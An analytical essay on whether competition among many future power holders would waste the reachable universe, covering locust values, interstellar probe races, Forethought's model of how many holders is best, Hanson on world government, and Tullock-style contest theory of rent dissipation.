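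Carlsmith's main example of values that win because of their content is locust values, the wish only to expand and consume. If burning most of a galaxy got a traveller to the next one slightly sooner, a paperclip maker would rather not do it, and would gladly agree with its rivals that none of them should. Locusts would refuse, because the burning is what they want. Anyone who copies them arrives just as early but has nothing left to use for anything else. Locusts will gain little from such burning if it brings only a tiny advantage, or if others can defend what they hold with few resources.

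Carlsmith lists other handicaps that come from what people value. Some people will not lie or kill to win, and some must protect fragile human bodies. Others use resources to ensure that their successors share their aims, while a rival who doesn't care about its successors can use those resources elsewhere. After the talk, a questioner objected that such handicaps might hamper bad values as often as good ones. Carlsmith agreed that he had picked the rival to suit the argument. Some possible set of values very probably has an advantage over one's own, but the values that actually arise may not include the dangerous ones. Competitive strength also may not form a single ranking, since A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A.

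A locust world might also be less bleak than the name suggests. To compete with intelligent rivals in crossing space, its inhabitants would probably have to be intelligent and keep learning. Many of them would be conscious if any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, which Carlsmith considers an open question. He is more doubtful that such a world would contain pleasure and beauty, and he doubts that selection would preserve kindness to the weak, who have little to offer in return. He concludes that such a world could be very bad, and that this is likely enough to justify some limits on competition.

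Those limits have dangers of their own. Preventing locust values from arising means controlling what minds others may create, or how fast they may multiply and spread, and whoever has that much control could use it to stop all change. Assadi adds that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, which is what makes value erosion a threat, then a decision to restrain competition may not have much effect. In a multipolar future, each power holder could keep locusts out of its own share but would need the others' agreement to keep them out of theirs.

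## The view that the waste is small and ends once space is settled

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that caring about things other than expansion would make almost no difference to how fast a civilisation spreads through space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even misery. The Locusts' values could win them the race only if caring about other things slowed the Eudaimonians down.

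If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, nobody could do much about the loss. But if the two civilisations divided space evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as a universe that the Eudaimonians had to themselves. Shulman expected something close to this, because the Eudaimonians can imitate the Locusts until the race is over. They can travel at nearly the highest possible speed until they reach the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then start building the societies they want, like the music lovers who put off their concerts.

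### How little the values weigh

A probe that can build more probes from local materials needs engines, fuel, factories, an AI system to run them, star charts and a vast technical library. The software and data might fill many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Instructions to create happy societies at the end would add perhaps a billionth to that, and the makers could avoid even this addition by telling the probe to obey orders sent later. The data are only a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a distance light crosses in under four days. Chance events such as collisions with debris would make a bigger difference.

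The conclusion holds even if Shulman's guess is too low, up to a point. If the two civilisations start ten light years apart, each is up to ten light years closer to the galaxies on its own side. A penalty of one part in a billion, a thousand times Shulman's figure, would cancel that lead over a distance of ten billion light years. With a larger penalty, the Locusts could start reaching galaxies first on both sides.

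The size of the universe matters for the same reason. On Ord's figures, cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can travel to about 16.5 billion light years, and over that distance a penalty of one part in a trillion would leave the Eudaimonians less than a light-week behind. If unclaimed galaxies went on forever, the same penalty would eventually put them so far behind that the Locusts would surround them.

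Like Assadi, Shulman thought that digital error correction could protect a probe's aims from mutation. If each stored copy of an instruction has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular error, a probe that keeps three copies and follows the majority will go wrong about three times in a trillion, and one that keeps five about once in 10¹⁷. This protects the instructions from accidental damage, but it does not help if the founders wrote them badly, or if a machine that has to reason about new situations for billions of years comes to interpret them differently.

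### When burning stops being worthwhile

Locusts behind the front can still try to help those ahead. They might dismantle solar systems to build rockets with one chance in ten trillion of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes that help the leaders go very slightly faster. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do such things too at first, whenever the territory they gained was worth more than the resources they used up.

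That calculation changes as the universe fills up. A colony founded early may have a great many descendants, so a small gain in speed is worth a lot to it. A colony in one of the last free galaxies will have none, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn that galaxy. They could cut back long before then. If they burnt everything within half the final distance and nothing beyond it, they would lose only an eighth of their territory. But the Locusts would go on burning for as long as it helped them expand at all, so the Eudaimonians would still regard the other half of the universe as lost.

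Hanson, whose model of an open race had prompted the argument, largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that whoever controls a large part of the frontier at the start can control a large part of whatever remains unburnt, provided they first compete as hard as everyone else. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. The founders still need enough patience to write the program, and to leave it alone while they can still change it. If Hanson is right, early inequality also persists, because a group that begins with a tenth of the frontier can expect about a tenth of what survives.

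One commenter doubted that anyone would send such instructions, since their makers would gain nothing personally. The reply was that launching any probes would take a huge effort, and few people would support a project whose only purpose was to create locusts. The commenter also asked whether the probes might suffer, for instance if running out of energy felt like starving. Probes would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, and would be on standby for most of the journey, so they would do little computing compared with settled worlds. Any suffering in them would therefore be a small part of the total, unless settled worlds are rare or contain very little welfare.

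### What more speed takes

Shulman's argument assumes that both civilisations can afford to travel at nearly the highest possible speed. Sandberg calculated what that would take, using the Lorentz factor γ, which is a moving body's total energy divided by its energy at rest. The energy of motion is therefore γ − 1 times the rest energy. If a fraction f of a group's mass R becomes probes and the rest drives them, the two sides must balance:

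(γ − 1) · f · R · c² = (1 − f) · R · c²

R and c² cancel, leaving γ = 1/f. A group that keeps a tenth of its mass as probes can give them a γ of 10. Substituting 1/f for γ in the standard relation for speed, v = c√(1 − 1/γ²), gives v = c√(1 − f²), the formula used for the earlier race between two groups. The table applies this formula to the same galaxy, two million light years away.

| Speed (share of light speed) | γ | Mass left as probes (%) | Years to arrive | Years gained on the row above |
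|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 43.6 | 2,222,000 | – |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 2,020,000 | 202,000 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 2,002,000 | 18,200 |
| 0.9999 | 70.7 | 1.4 | 2,000,200 | 1,800 |

Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the extra speed increases the distance a probe covers in a given time by about 0.9 per cent, and the volume within reach by 2.7 per cent. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 multiplies the energy by more than three again and increases the distance by less than a tenth of a per cent.

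These diminishing returns do not stop a race by themselves, because arriving 18,200 years earlier could decide who gets the galaxy. Sandberg expects little waste mainly because even very fast probes take few resources compared with the space they open up. The energy needed to launch a given fleet is proportional to γ − 1. If a group collects its fuel from a sphere around its home, the mass available is proportional to the cube of the sphere's radius, so the radius it needs grows only as the cube root of γ − 1. Even for a γ of 100 million, at which photons left over from the Big Bang would start producing pairs of particles when they hit the probe, the sphere would have to be only 464 times as wide as for a γ of 2.

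Suppose a group wants to deliver one tonne to each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe at 99.5 per cent of light speed (γ = 10). A probe that brakes with a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, must set out with about 20 times the mass it delivers. Launching it takes energy equivalent to ten times that starting mass, so each star requires 200 tonnes and the whole fleet about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, roughly the mass of Jupiter. If the probes had to brake with fusion rockets, the total would be about four million Suns. If launching also wasted all but a millionth of the energy, the total would be about four trillion Suns, which is still only one star in 2.4 billion. Nobody knows how to build any of these machines, but the estimate could be wrong by a very large factor and the total would still be a small share of the reachable stars. The waste from competition would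 be smaller still, because a sole owner would also want fast probes.

### A small waste can still leave one winner

A race that wastes very little may still divide space very unevenly. Sandberg concludes that if each group can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources gets everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same galaxies as the other group and uses its extra resources to make them faster. If one group has 51 per cent of the resources and the other 49, and they send equal fleets with a γ of 10.2 and 9.8 respectively, the richer group's probes arrive about 800 years earlier over two million light years. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of places, but the richer one could do the same.

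Shulman's even split therefore depends on the two civilisations being closely matched, or on each having a head start on its own side. When one is richer and watches the other closely, few resources are wasted, but the poorer one gains no new territory, so a single power largely controls the frontier.

A poorer group can use surprise to beat a richer one to a destination. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group uses 80 per cent of a solar system's resources on a flight to a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years by the direct route, but if it first spends a few years seizing resources close to home, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. To overtake its rival, it must gather resources for between 7 and 40 years. The richer group could have done the same, and Sandberg considers its failure to do so a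 major strategic mistake. Both groups should begin by harvesting nearby space, so a race can use up more than their original homes.

Groups can also gain by waiting. Over a billion light years, a speed improvement of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Groups that expect their technology to improve may therefore delay launching until it stops improving. But by then the richer group's advantage will be decisive, so the poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret.

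### More ships instead of faster ones

At some point, extra energy no longer makes a probe faster. Space contains a thin gas, which acts as a beam of radiation on a fast probe. Sandberg calculates that at a γ of 2, the gas delivers 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front. A cube one metre across would reach 1,800 kelvin, about the melting point of iron, at a γ of 12, although a thin rod with a front of one square centimetre could reach a γ of 96 before getting that hot. Dust also limits speed, since a single grain can destroy a light probe.

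Sandberg accepts that a group might sensibly spend almost any amount on additional probes in two situations. The first is when the route is so dangerous that most probes will fail. If one probe in e (about 2.7) survives a certain distance, a group needs about 22,000 probes to get one across ten times that distance, and 485 million to get one across twenty times. Sandberg notes that usually either the route is safe enough for a few probes or the number needed quickly becomes enormous.

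In the second, both rivals have reached the speed limit and send extra probes to raise their chance of arriving first. Suppose every probe has the same chance of arriving first. If both groups send 100, each has an even chance of winning. A group that sends 300 raises its chance to 75 per cent, until its rival also sends 300 and the chances are even again. Sandberg treats this as an exception, but it seems a good description of two advanced groups with plenty of fuel, because reaching the speed limit uses so little of what they have.

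Even so, probes sent directly from home can burn only what the groups hold at home. On the figures above, the mass of one Sun would be enough to send 1,000 one-tonne probes to each of the 10²² stars. A race could burn a large share of the universe only if the colonies along the way also used their resources for it.

*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* challenges Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai compared space to a commons that the colonists could ruin rather than a fixed prize. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered that possible but pretty unlikely. He thought a tiny fraction of resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to maximum speed, though he said he had not looked into it seriously. He also expected the parties to bargain easily, since he thought few of them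 would have locust values.

Another participant agreed with Greenblatt and pointed to the time it takes to turn matter into speed. By the time a colony has slowed down and started harvesting, the front may already be far away. Dai accepted that his first argument, about the energy needed for speed, had not settled the matter, and offered another. Colonists could send more ships, including warships and escorts, instead of faster ones. They might have to cross the universe in hops of perhaps ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. And they might convert stars into energy quickly, for instance by feeding matter to small black holes, which radiate it away. Each colony would then have new targets within range and could use up its whole galaxy competing for them. Dai also described a simple game in which two rivals each use up half of what they own, though the result depends on how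 the rules divide the prize.

The amount of this waste depends mainly on how fast colonies harvest. On Ord's figures, neighbouring galaxies are about 10 million light years apart on average, so Dai's hops would be about 100 million light years long. If the front moves at nearly the speed of light, a new colony has unclaimed galaxies within range for at most about 100 million years. In that time, a star like the Sun gives off about 1 per cent of its lifetime's light, which carries away less than a hundred-thousandth of its mass. Even if the colony also used up every planet and asteroid, more than 99 per cent of the mass would remain.

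If colonies could convert entire stars within that time, all except those within one hop of the final edge would have a reason to burn at least some of what they held. The colonies near the edge would have no further targets, but they would hold only about 2 per cent of all galaxies, so the eventual end of the race, which Shulman points to, would save very little. How much the other colonies burnt would depend on how much a larger fleet improved their chances.

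Black holes may not allow such fast conversion. One with the mass of a star radiates almost nothing. One small enough to radiate strongly would be smaller than a proton, and its owners would have to push matter into it against the outgoing radiation. That may be possible, and some other method might work, but the argument for large waste currently relies on a machine that nobody has designed.

Shorter hops also give selection more chances to act. Cosmic expansion means that slow probes get farther if they stop and relaunch. According to Sandberg, a probe travelling at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light years if it accelerates only once, and about 7.5 billion if it stops every billion years to launch again. That would be only about a hundred stops in 100 billion years. Dai's hops are shorter, so there would be about 165 of them between here and the edge, which is still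 far fewer than the thousands that Hanson's colonists make in crossing a single galaxy.

Another commenter had once thought Hanson was probably right, but after studying the question lowered the probability to about 30 per cent. Hanson's papers do not estimate the loss, and the commenter pointed out that they are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. Colonists could also probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, though selection might matter more between galaxies. The commenter still took seriously the possibility that rivals would send more and more ships to fight over each new system, and saw no strong argument either way. That seems fair, because the physics makes it unlikely that a race for speed alone would waste much, but does not limit how many ships rivals will send.

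### Using resources too soon

Resources that survive the race could still lose value if their owners use them too early. In 2016 Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilisations might be dormant now, waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. It relies on Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

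E = k · T · ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat, and k is a physical constant. Deep space is now about 2.7 kelvin. As the universe expands, it will approach a minimum roughly 10³⁰ times colder, so the same energy would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. The temperature of the background radiation halves each time distances double, so reaching that minimum would take about a hundred doublings, or 1.2 trillion years.

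If this is right, almost all the value of a galaxy lies in the very distant future, at least for someone who wants to run as many minds as possible. Sandberg therefore warned that early conflicts, or incentives to use resources before then, could cause massive losses. A sole owner could wait, but one who expected a rival to seize the galaxy within a million years might use everything now and get 10⁻³⁰ of what waiting would have yielded. One participant in the discussion under Shulman's argument conceded that defence might interfere with extracting energy over trillions of years, but noted that the owner could at least use the resources quickly for computing.

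In a 2019 reply, Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel disputed the factor of 10³⁰. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković had assumed that a computer must get rid of its disorder by sending heat into the background of space. But it can also transfer the disorder to anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be. For example, if all the gas molecules in a tank start in the left half, each can take up one bit of disorder as the gas spreads out, because it may then be on either side. A thousand molecules can therefore absorb a thousand erased bits, whatever the temperature of space. The universe already has vast stores of matter in such orderly states, and waiting does not increase the number of bits they can absorb.

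Bennett, Hanson and Riedel also built an explicit model of the process, which the original argument lacked, and used it to show where that argument fails. Their objection appears sound, and it removes the main reason for thinking that early use would destroy nearly everything. An owner in a hurry might well still waste a great deal by running inefficient machines that pour heat into today's sky. But an owner who feared a rival and had good machines could use a galaxy early and lose little. Fuel burnt in the race is gone on either view, and waiting would not have changed what fraction of the galaxy it was.

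## The view that many holders are worth the losses they bring

If rivals waste only a small part of the universe, the value of the future depends mostly on what they do with the rest. Forethought bases its case for many power holders on this point. In its 2026 essay on moral diversity, it estimates that somewhere between 10,000 and a million holders would give the best prospect of a nearly ideal future. That is far more people than any junta has, but far from everybody, since a million is only about one in 8,000 of those alive today.

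### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

The estimate relies on a simple model that Forethought credits to the philosopher William MacAskill. The model has three types of holder. Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as they can with diverse, flourishing societies. Rivals want just as much of it for an incompatible purpose, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Easygoers want a good life for people in the Milky Way and care little about anything farther away. Forethought assumes that most holders are easygoers.

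In the model, the bodhisattvas' values are correct, meaning that the essay's author would endorse them on reflection. Readers who disagree can substitute their own ideal, though they may also have to change their estimate of how many people share it.

Suppose that an auction divides up space. The easygoers bid for the Milky Way and its neighbours and leave the rest, so the bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant galaxies cheaply. Those are nearly all the galaxies there are. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the share of the best possible value that they achieve is

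B / (R + B)

One bodhisattva achieves a quarter of the possible value if it has three rivals, and almost all of it if it has none, even among 10,000 easygoers. Without any bodhisattvas, the value is close to zero.

Now suppose that chance picks N holders from a population in which a fraction p are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals. Whenever the holders include at least one of either type, the bodhisattvas' share is p/(p + q) on average. The expected value is this share multiplied by the chance that at least one is present:

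p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value is 0.01 per cent with a single holder and about 43 per cent with 10,000 holders. With more holders it levels off at 50 per cent, because they add rivals as well as bodhisattvas.

Having more holders does not give bodhisattvas more power on average. A lone ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva, and a million holders would include about a hundred bodhisattvas, who would start with 0.01 per cent of all wealth. Those hundred would achieve far more than a lone ruler would on average, because the easygoers would sell them the distant galaxies for very little, whereas a lone easygoer would have nobody to sell to.

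The gain therefore depends on everyone respecting the sale. Someone must stop the losing bidders from launching probes anyway, and an authority that could do this everywhere would be a singleton. Without such an authority, the bodhisattvas and rivals would still be the only holders who wanted the distant galaxies, but they would have to race for them.

### How rare the good holders are

Forethought estimates the share of people who are bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good. Of those, 10 to 50 per cent might reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of the people who do might have started from the right intuitions. The resulting estimate ranges from one person in a million to one in four.

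Someone who thinks every power of ten in that range is equally likely should expect each tenfold increase in holders to add about the same value. Going from 10 holders to 100 helps if bodhisattvas are roughly one in 100, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 helps if they are roughly one in 100,000. The gains stop at around a million holders, because even the rarest type is probably present by then.

The case for thousands of holders rather than ten thus requires bodhisattvas to be rare. If one person in four were a bodhisattva, ten holders chosen at random would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one. Nobody has measured the rate, and measuring it would be hard because it depends on what people would want after long reflection, with resources that nobody has ever owned.

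The number of rivals matters as much. Forethought expects rivals to be about as common as bodhisattvas, because both must care about remote galaxies and have a use for vast resources. But if one person in 1,000 is a rival and one in a million is a bodhisattva, the expected value levels off at only 0.1 per cent after a few thousand holders. If more than a tenth of holders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas can achieve very little. Forethought then relies on a different benefit of having many holders. *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes how holders might agree to pay jointly for things that each of them values a little.

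### Adding destroyers

More holders also means more chances of including someone terrible. Forethought adds a fourth type, destroyers, any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, or start a race for space that uses up nearly everything. If a fraction d of people are destroyers, the expected value becomes

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N]

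The table keeps bodhisattvas and rivals at one in 10,000 each and shows what happens if one person in a million is a destroyer.

| Holders | Expected value without destroyers (%) | Expected value with destroyers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| 100,000 | 50.0 | 45.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0 | 18.4 |

With few holders, there is probably no bodhisattva among them, so a destroyer has little to spoil. Once there are enough holders that at least one is almost certainly a bodhisattva, adding another does little except raise the chance of a destroyer. At these rates, the best number of holders is about 27,000.

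The best number of holders changes much less than the rate of destroyers does. If destroyers were one in 10,000, the best number would be about 5,500, and if they were one in 100 million, it would be about 50,000. The expected value at the best number is 19 per cent in the first case and almost 50 per cent in the second. For the same range of rates, Forethought's own guess is that the best number is about 10,000, which is the lower end of its overall estimate. The upper end, a million, comes from leaving destroyers out.

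Forethought gives destroyers less weight than it gives the rest of the model. It thinks the other holders would probably foresee the danger and demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. This would work only if they could hold back a party that refused. A value of zero is too pessimistic for races, since even Hanson's colonists leave most of each star's mass unburnt.

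### Holders who resemble one another

In the model, any two holders also differ as much as two people chosen at random from everyone alive. Real holders would probably be much more alike. People who seize power together tend to know one another already, and they may all come from one company or one government. If 10,000 holders belonged to 100 groups and the members of each group all had the same values, the effect would be the same as choosing only 100 holders at random. In the table, that reduces the expected value from 43 per cent to 1 per cent.

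Forethought accepts this as a major limitation, especially when the holders are few. It thinks the problem would be milder if power passed to everyone who owns capital, a more varied group. It concludes that preventing a coup by a small group with advanced AI matters more than preventing a broader concentration of power, such as rising wealth inequality. This conclusion is more robust than the number, because plotters would be both few and similar.

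Forethought thinks the best number of power holders is probably higher than the range its model gives. The model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the possibility that the people who win such power are worse than average. It also assumes that twice the resources always do twice the good. If a good person can achieve most of what matters with a modest share of resources, it becomes more important that at least one good person has a share.

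### Disagreement among equals

Forethought also argues that holders might arrive at better values by arguing with one another than by developing their values separately. A dictator's advisers depend on him for everything, so they have little reason to tell him he is wrong, and AI systems that flatter him would make this worse. Another power holder is independent enough to disagree with him. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having between ten and a hundred holders instead of one, or several ideological groups instead of a single uniform one. The holders would have to spend time together, though, and they might prefer friends and AI systems that agree with them.

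Having more holders of power could help because some of them might champion rare views. For example, nearly everyone might care only about conscious experience, when something very different also matters and they would pursue it if they knew of it. A holder who already believed that it matters could use AI systems to develop the strongest version of the view and then try to persuade the rest. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post, reports a similar argument from a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who expect most unusual moral visions to be mistaken but a few to be real advances, as early opposition to slavery was.

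However, many early opponents of slavery had little power, so a rare view can spread even if no ruler holds it at first. Forethought replies that people without power may lack the AI labour to develop their ideas, be afraid to offend the holders they depend on, or find that no holder takes them seriously.

A sufficiently curious holder wouldn't need other people to champion moral views, because they could tell AI systems to make the best case for every known view and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, so the argument supports having up to about 10,000 holders. But a holder could hear a good argument and not be moved by it. Today's heads of state have many equals who disagree with them, and it isn't obvious that this has improved their values.

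### Competition as a protection against decay

Some people value decentralisation for reasons largely unrelated to rare moral insight. Hanson's model predicts that an open race uses up the frontier's resources, yet his later writing leans towards competition because he also fears the authority that could stop the race. In *Will World Government Rot?* he grants that global governance can suppress wars between states and deal with problems such as climate change, but he worries that it might slowly decay.

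He compares systems that decay with systems that keep improving. Large software systems usually decay. Each new feature or hardware change ties together parts that used to be separate, so the next change affects more of the program and takes more work. Eventually the owners discard the program and write a new one. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, though a ruler sometimes simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, but an industry with many firms keeps innovating. Life on Earth also keeps spreading into new niches, although every organism dies.

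In systems that keep improving, something else can take over when one part fails. Governments have usually had competitors too, as Hanson observes in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, but a world government would have none.

Hanson argues by analogy and ends with questions, including whether a simple and modular world government would escape decay. Nobody can check, because no world government has existed. Hanson later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. But a state with rivals may fall because a neighbour has overtaken it, which could not happen to a world government.

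Stagnation would also have to last a very long time before much of the universe was lost. On Ord's figures, a delay of a million years puts only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach. If a decaying government collapsed after 10,000 years and something better followed, the people living under it might suffer badly, but almost all the galaxies would still be within reach. The loss would be large if everyone died, or if the government stayed strong enough to suppress any successor.

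In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson takes up the more dangerous case of a world government that works well. He thinks existing forms of government are too incompetent at large scale to run the world for long, but that futarchy, his own proposal, might do better. Under futarchy, citizens would choose measurable goals, and betting markets would select the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals while the population dwindled comfortably towards extinction. Hanson thinks the same system might get people to the stars if it had a different long-term goal. So he objects to central control partly because it might be given the wrong goal.

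Having many holders of power does not guarantee competition. Hanson notes that national policies on medicine, finance, nuclear power and aviation already converge, because officials are reluctant to stray far from what their counterparts abroad believe. A world government could also allow much competition beneath it. One reader suggested to Hanson that such a government should deal with planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units.

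An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to a world government because people could hardly ever escape it. People can now sometimes move to a country that suits them better, which gives governments a reason to compete for them. But someone who wants to leave needs another power to let them in, so even ten thousand holders would offer most people no more escape than one ruler if their borders were closed.

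### Cooperation without a central power

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (2022), in *Gaming the future*, are more hopeful about life without a central power. They describe civilisation as a game whose players value different things. A trade that both sides accept leaves each better off by its own standards, so the players can cooperate without agreeing on what is good. In the chapter *Welcome New Players*, they extend this to AI systems, which they expect to become major players with many different goals.

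They consider it dangerous to concentrate the means of violence in a state that nobody can check. As an alternative, they propose in the book's overview chapter defence systems in which many parties monitor one another, with cryptography to protect their privacy. They admit that the full systems are hard to imagine, but small precedents exist. Black boxes keep permanent records of what automated systems do, and smartphone cameras have made it easier to hold law enforcement to account.

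Voluntary trade works less well when a deal between two parties harms a third, or when someone refuses every deal, as a holder with locust values would. Monitoring would reveal that holder's behavior, but somebody would still have to stop it. If the other parties could reliably stop such a holder, their shared rules would amount to a singleton without a central government. Like any common authority, these rules would be easier to set up before anyone leaves.

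## How much of a prize rivals spend in winning it

If probes leave before anyone has agreed on rules, the loss depends on how much fuel the rivals burn. Colonists at Hanson's front have no real choice, because those who hold back drop out of the front. Power holders at the start of a race can choose how much to burn, and because they care about what they keep as well as what they win, each must judge whether another unit of fuel will bring in more than a unit of territory. Economists have studied such choices since the 1960s, often to estimate how much firms waste on lobbying for monopolies and other favours.

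*The theory of contests* (Corchón) surveys this work. Every contest needs a rule that turns the parties' effort into chances of winning. The rule can instead divide the prize into shares, and a party that values half a galaxy as much as an even chance of a whole one will spend the same either way. The best-known rule, from the economist Gordon Tullock, works like a raffle in which each party's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets sold and nobody gets a refund on losing tickets.

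### A raffle for one galaxy

Two equal rivals want a prize worth 100 units of fuel. If each spends 1, each has an even chance of winning and can expect a net gain of 49. But a rival that spent 9 against the other's 1 would win nine times in ten and could expect a net gain of 81. The other would then spend more too, and they settle only when each spends 25. If one then went up to 30, it would spend 5 more and raise its expected winnings by only about 4.5. If it cut back to 20, it would save 5 but lower its expected winnings by about 5.6. So both stay at 25. Together they spend half the prize's value, and each still has an even chance of winning.

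The same reasoning works for n equal rivals and a prize V. A party that spends x while each of the others spends y can expect

x / (x + (n − 1)y) × V − x

It does best when one more unit of spending brings in exactly one more unit of prize. Differentiating with respect to x gives the condition

(n − 1)y × V / (x + (n − 1)y)² = 1

Equal rivals end up spending the same amount, so x = y. Each therefore spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend

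(n − 1)V / n

When rivals use up part of a prize's value in competing for it, economists call the loss rent dissipation. Two rivals together spend 50 per cent of the prize's value, ten spend 90 per cent and a hundred spend 99 per cent. The total rises even though each rival spends less, 25 per cent when there are two and 9 per cent when there are ten.

Making effort cheaper doesn't reduce the total that rivals spend. In Corchón's formula, the cost of a unit of effort cancels out of total spending. If engineers halve the price of a probe, the rivals send twice as many and spend the same amount. Hanson's colonists similarly turn every saving into more speed.

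The number of rivals can also grow until the gains disappear. Parties that could each earn 1 unit by doing something else will enter a raffle for 100 units until there are ten of them. Each then spends 9 on tickets, wins 10 on average and keeps the 1 it could have earned anyway, so the prize leaves none of them better off. A few power holders could avoid this if they control their own colonists, but if they can't, every independent colony becomes another rival.

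### When a small lead decides everything

In a raffle, someone who spends slightly more gets a slightly better chance of winning. In other contests, the same small advantage in spending improves the odds by more. Tullock allowed for this by raising each party's spending to a power r before working out its share. For each value of r, the table shows how often a party that spends 60 beats one that spends 40, and how much of the prize's value two equal rivals together spend trying to win it.

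| Exponent r | Chance of winning with 60 against 40 (%) | Share of the prize two equal rivals dissipate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 25 |
| 1 (raffle) | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 69 | 100 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 |

When r is between 0 and 2, the rivals together spend rV/2. When r is above 2, this formula gives more than the prize is worth, and Tullock took seriously the possibility that rivals might waste that much. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that rivals who calculate correctly would not, on average, spend more than the prize is worth. A party that expects competing to leave it worse off can spend nothing. But if one party spends nothing, the other can win by spending almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to compete again. Equal rivals therefore have no fixed amount that they can both settle on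 when r is above 2, and each has to vary its spending unpredictably.

With no limit on r, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the prize and the losers still pay their bids. For a prize of 100, each of two rivals picks a bid at random between 0 and 100. A bid of 70 wins 70 per cent of the time, so it brings in 70 on average, the same amount as the bid. Every other bid in that range also breaks even, so neither rival can gain by bidding differently. On average each bids 50, so together they spend the full value of the prize. In half of these auctions the two bids add up to more than 100.

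A race for a galaxy could follow either rule. If the fastest probe takes everything and neither side knows how much fuel the other has used, the race is close to an all-pay auction. If both sides have reached the speed limit and every probe has the same chance of arriving first, sending more probes is like buying more raffle tickets. Sandberg found that the richer side gets everywhere first. If each side can see what the other is doing, this moves the contest to the period before launch, when both are gathering fuel.

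### What lowers the waste

Rivals waste less when they are unequal. If one party values a galaxy at 100 and the other at 25, Corchón's formulas for the raffle imply that the first spends 16 and the second 4, for a total of 20, and that the first wins 80 per cent of the time. Parties that value the prize less may drop out altogether. When two parties value a galaxy at 100, a third that values it at 50 or less does best to spend nothing. In Forethought's model, the easygoers would stay out of the race for this reason, so in a future with ten thousand power holders, only a few might race.

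Unequal valuations can also make the race harder to stop, because a party that values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does better by racing than by accepting an equal split without a race. In the example, the keener party expects 64 from the race and would get only 50 from the split. Both parties would gain from a rule that gave the keener one four fifths of the galaxy, but they would first have to agree on which of them valued the galaxy more.

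Holders who share an aim have no need to race one another. Someone who wants distant galaxies to contain flourishing societies doesn't mind who founds them. Corchón considers contests between groups whose members all want the same result and contribute voluntarily. If each extra unit of effort takes as many resources as the last, a group spends the same total however many members it has, because each member leaves some of the work to the rest. A hundred people who want flourishing societies, facing a hundred who want space left untouched, would together spend half the value of the prize, the same as if there were one person on each side. A hundred people who each want to fill space with copies of themselves are a hundred separate sides, and would spend 99 per cent. On this account, the waste depends more on the number of incompatible aims than on the number of holders.

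Parties also spend little when effort hardly affects who wins, as in the top row of the table. If both sides can easily reach almost the speed of light, the one that starts ten light years closer will usually arrive first, and extra fuel will seldom change that. Small budgets also limit the waste, though they do the rivals little good. Two rivals with 10 units each will spend everything they have on a prize worth 100. Together they spend only a fifth of the prize's value, but they have nothing left at home.

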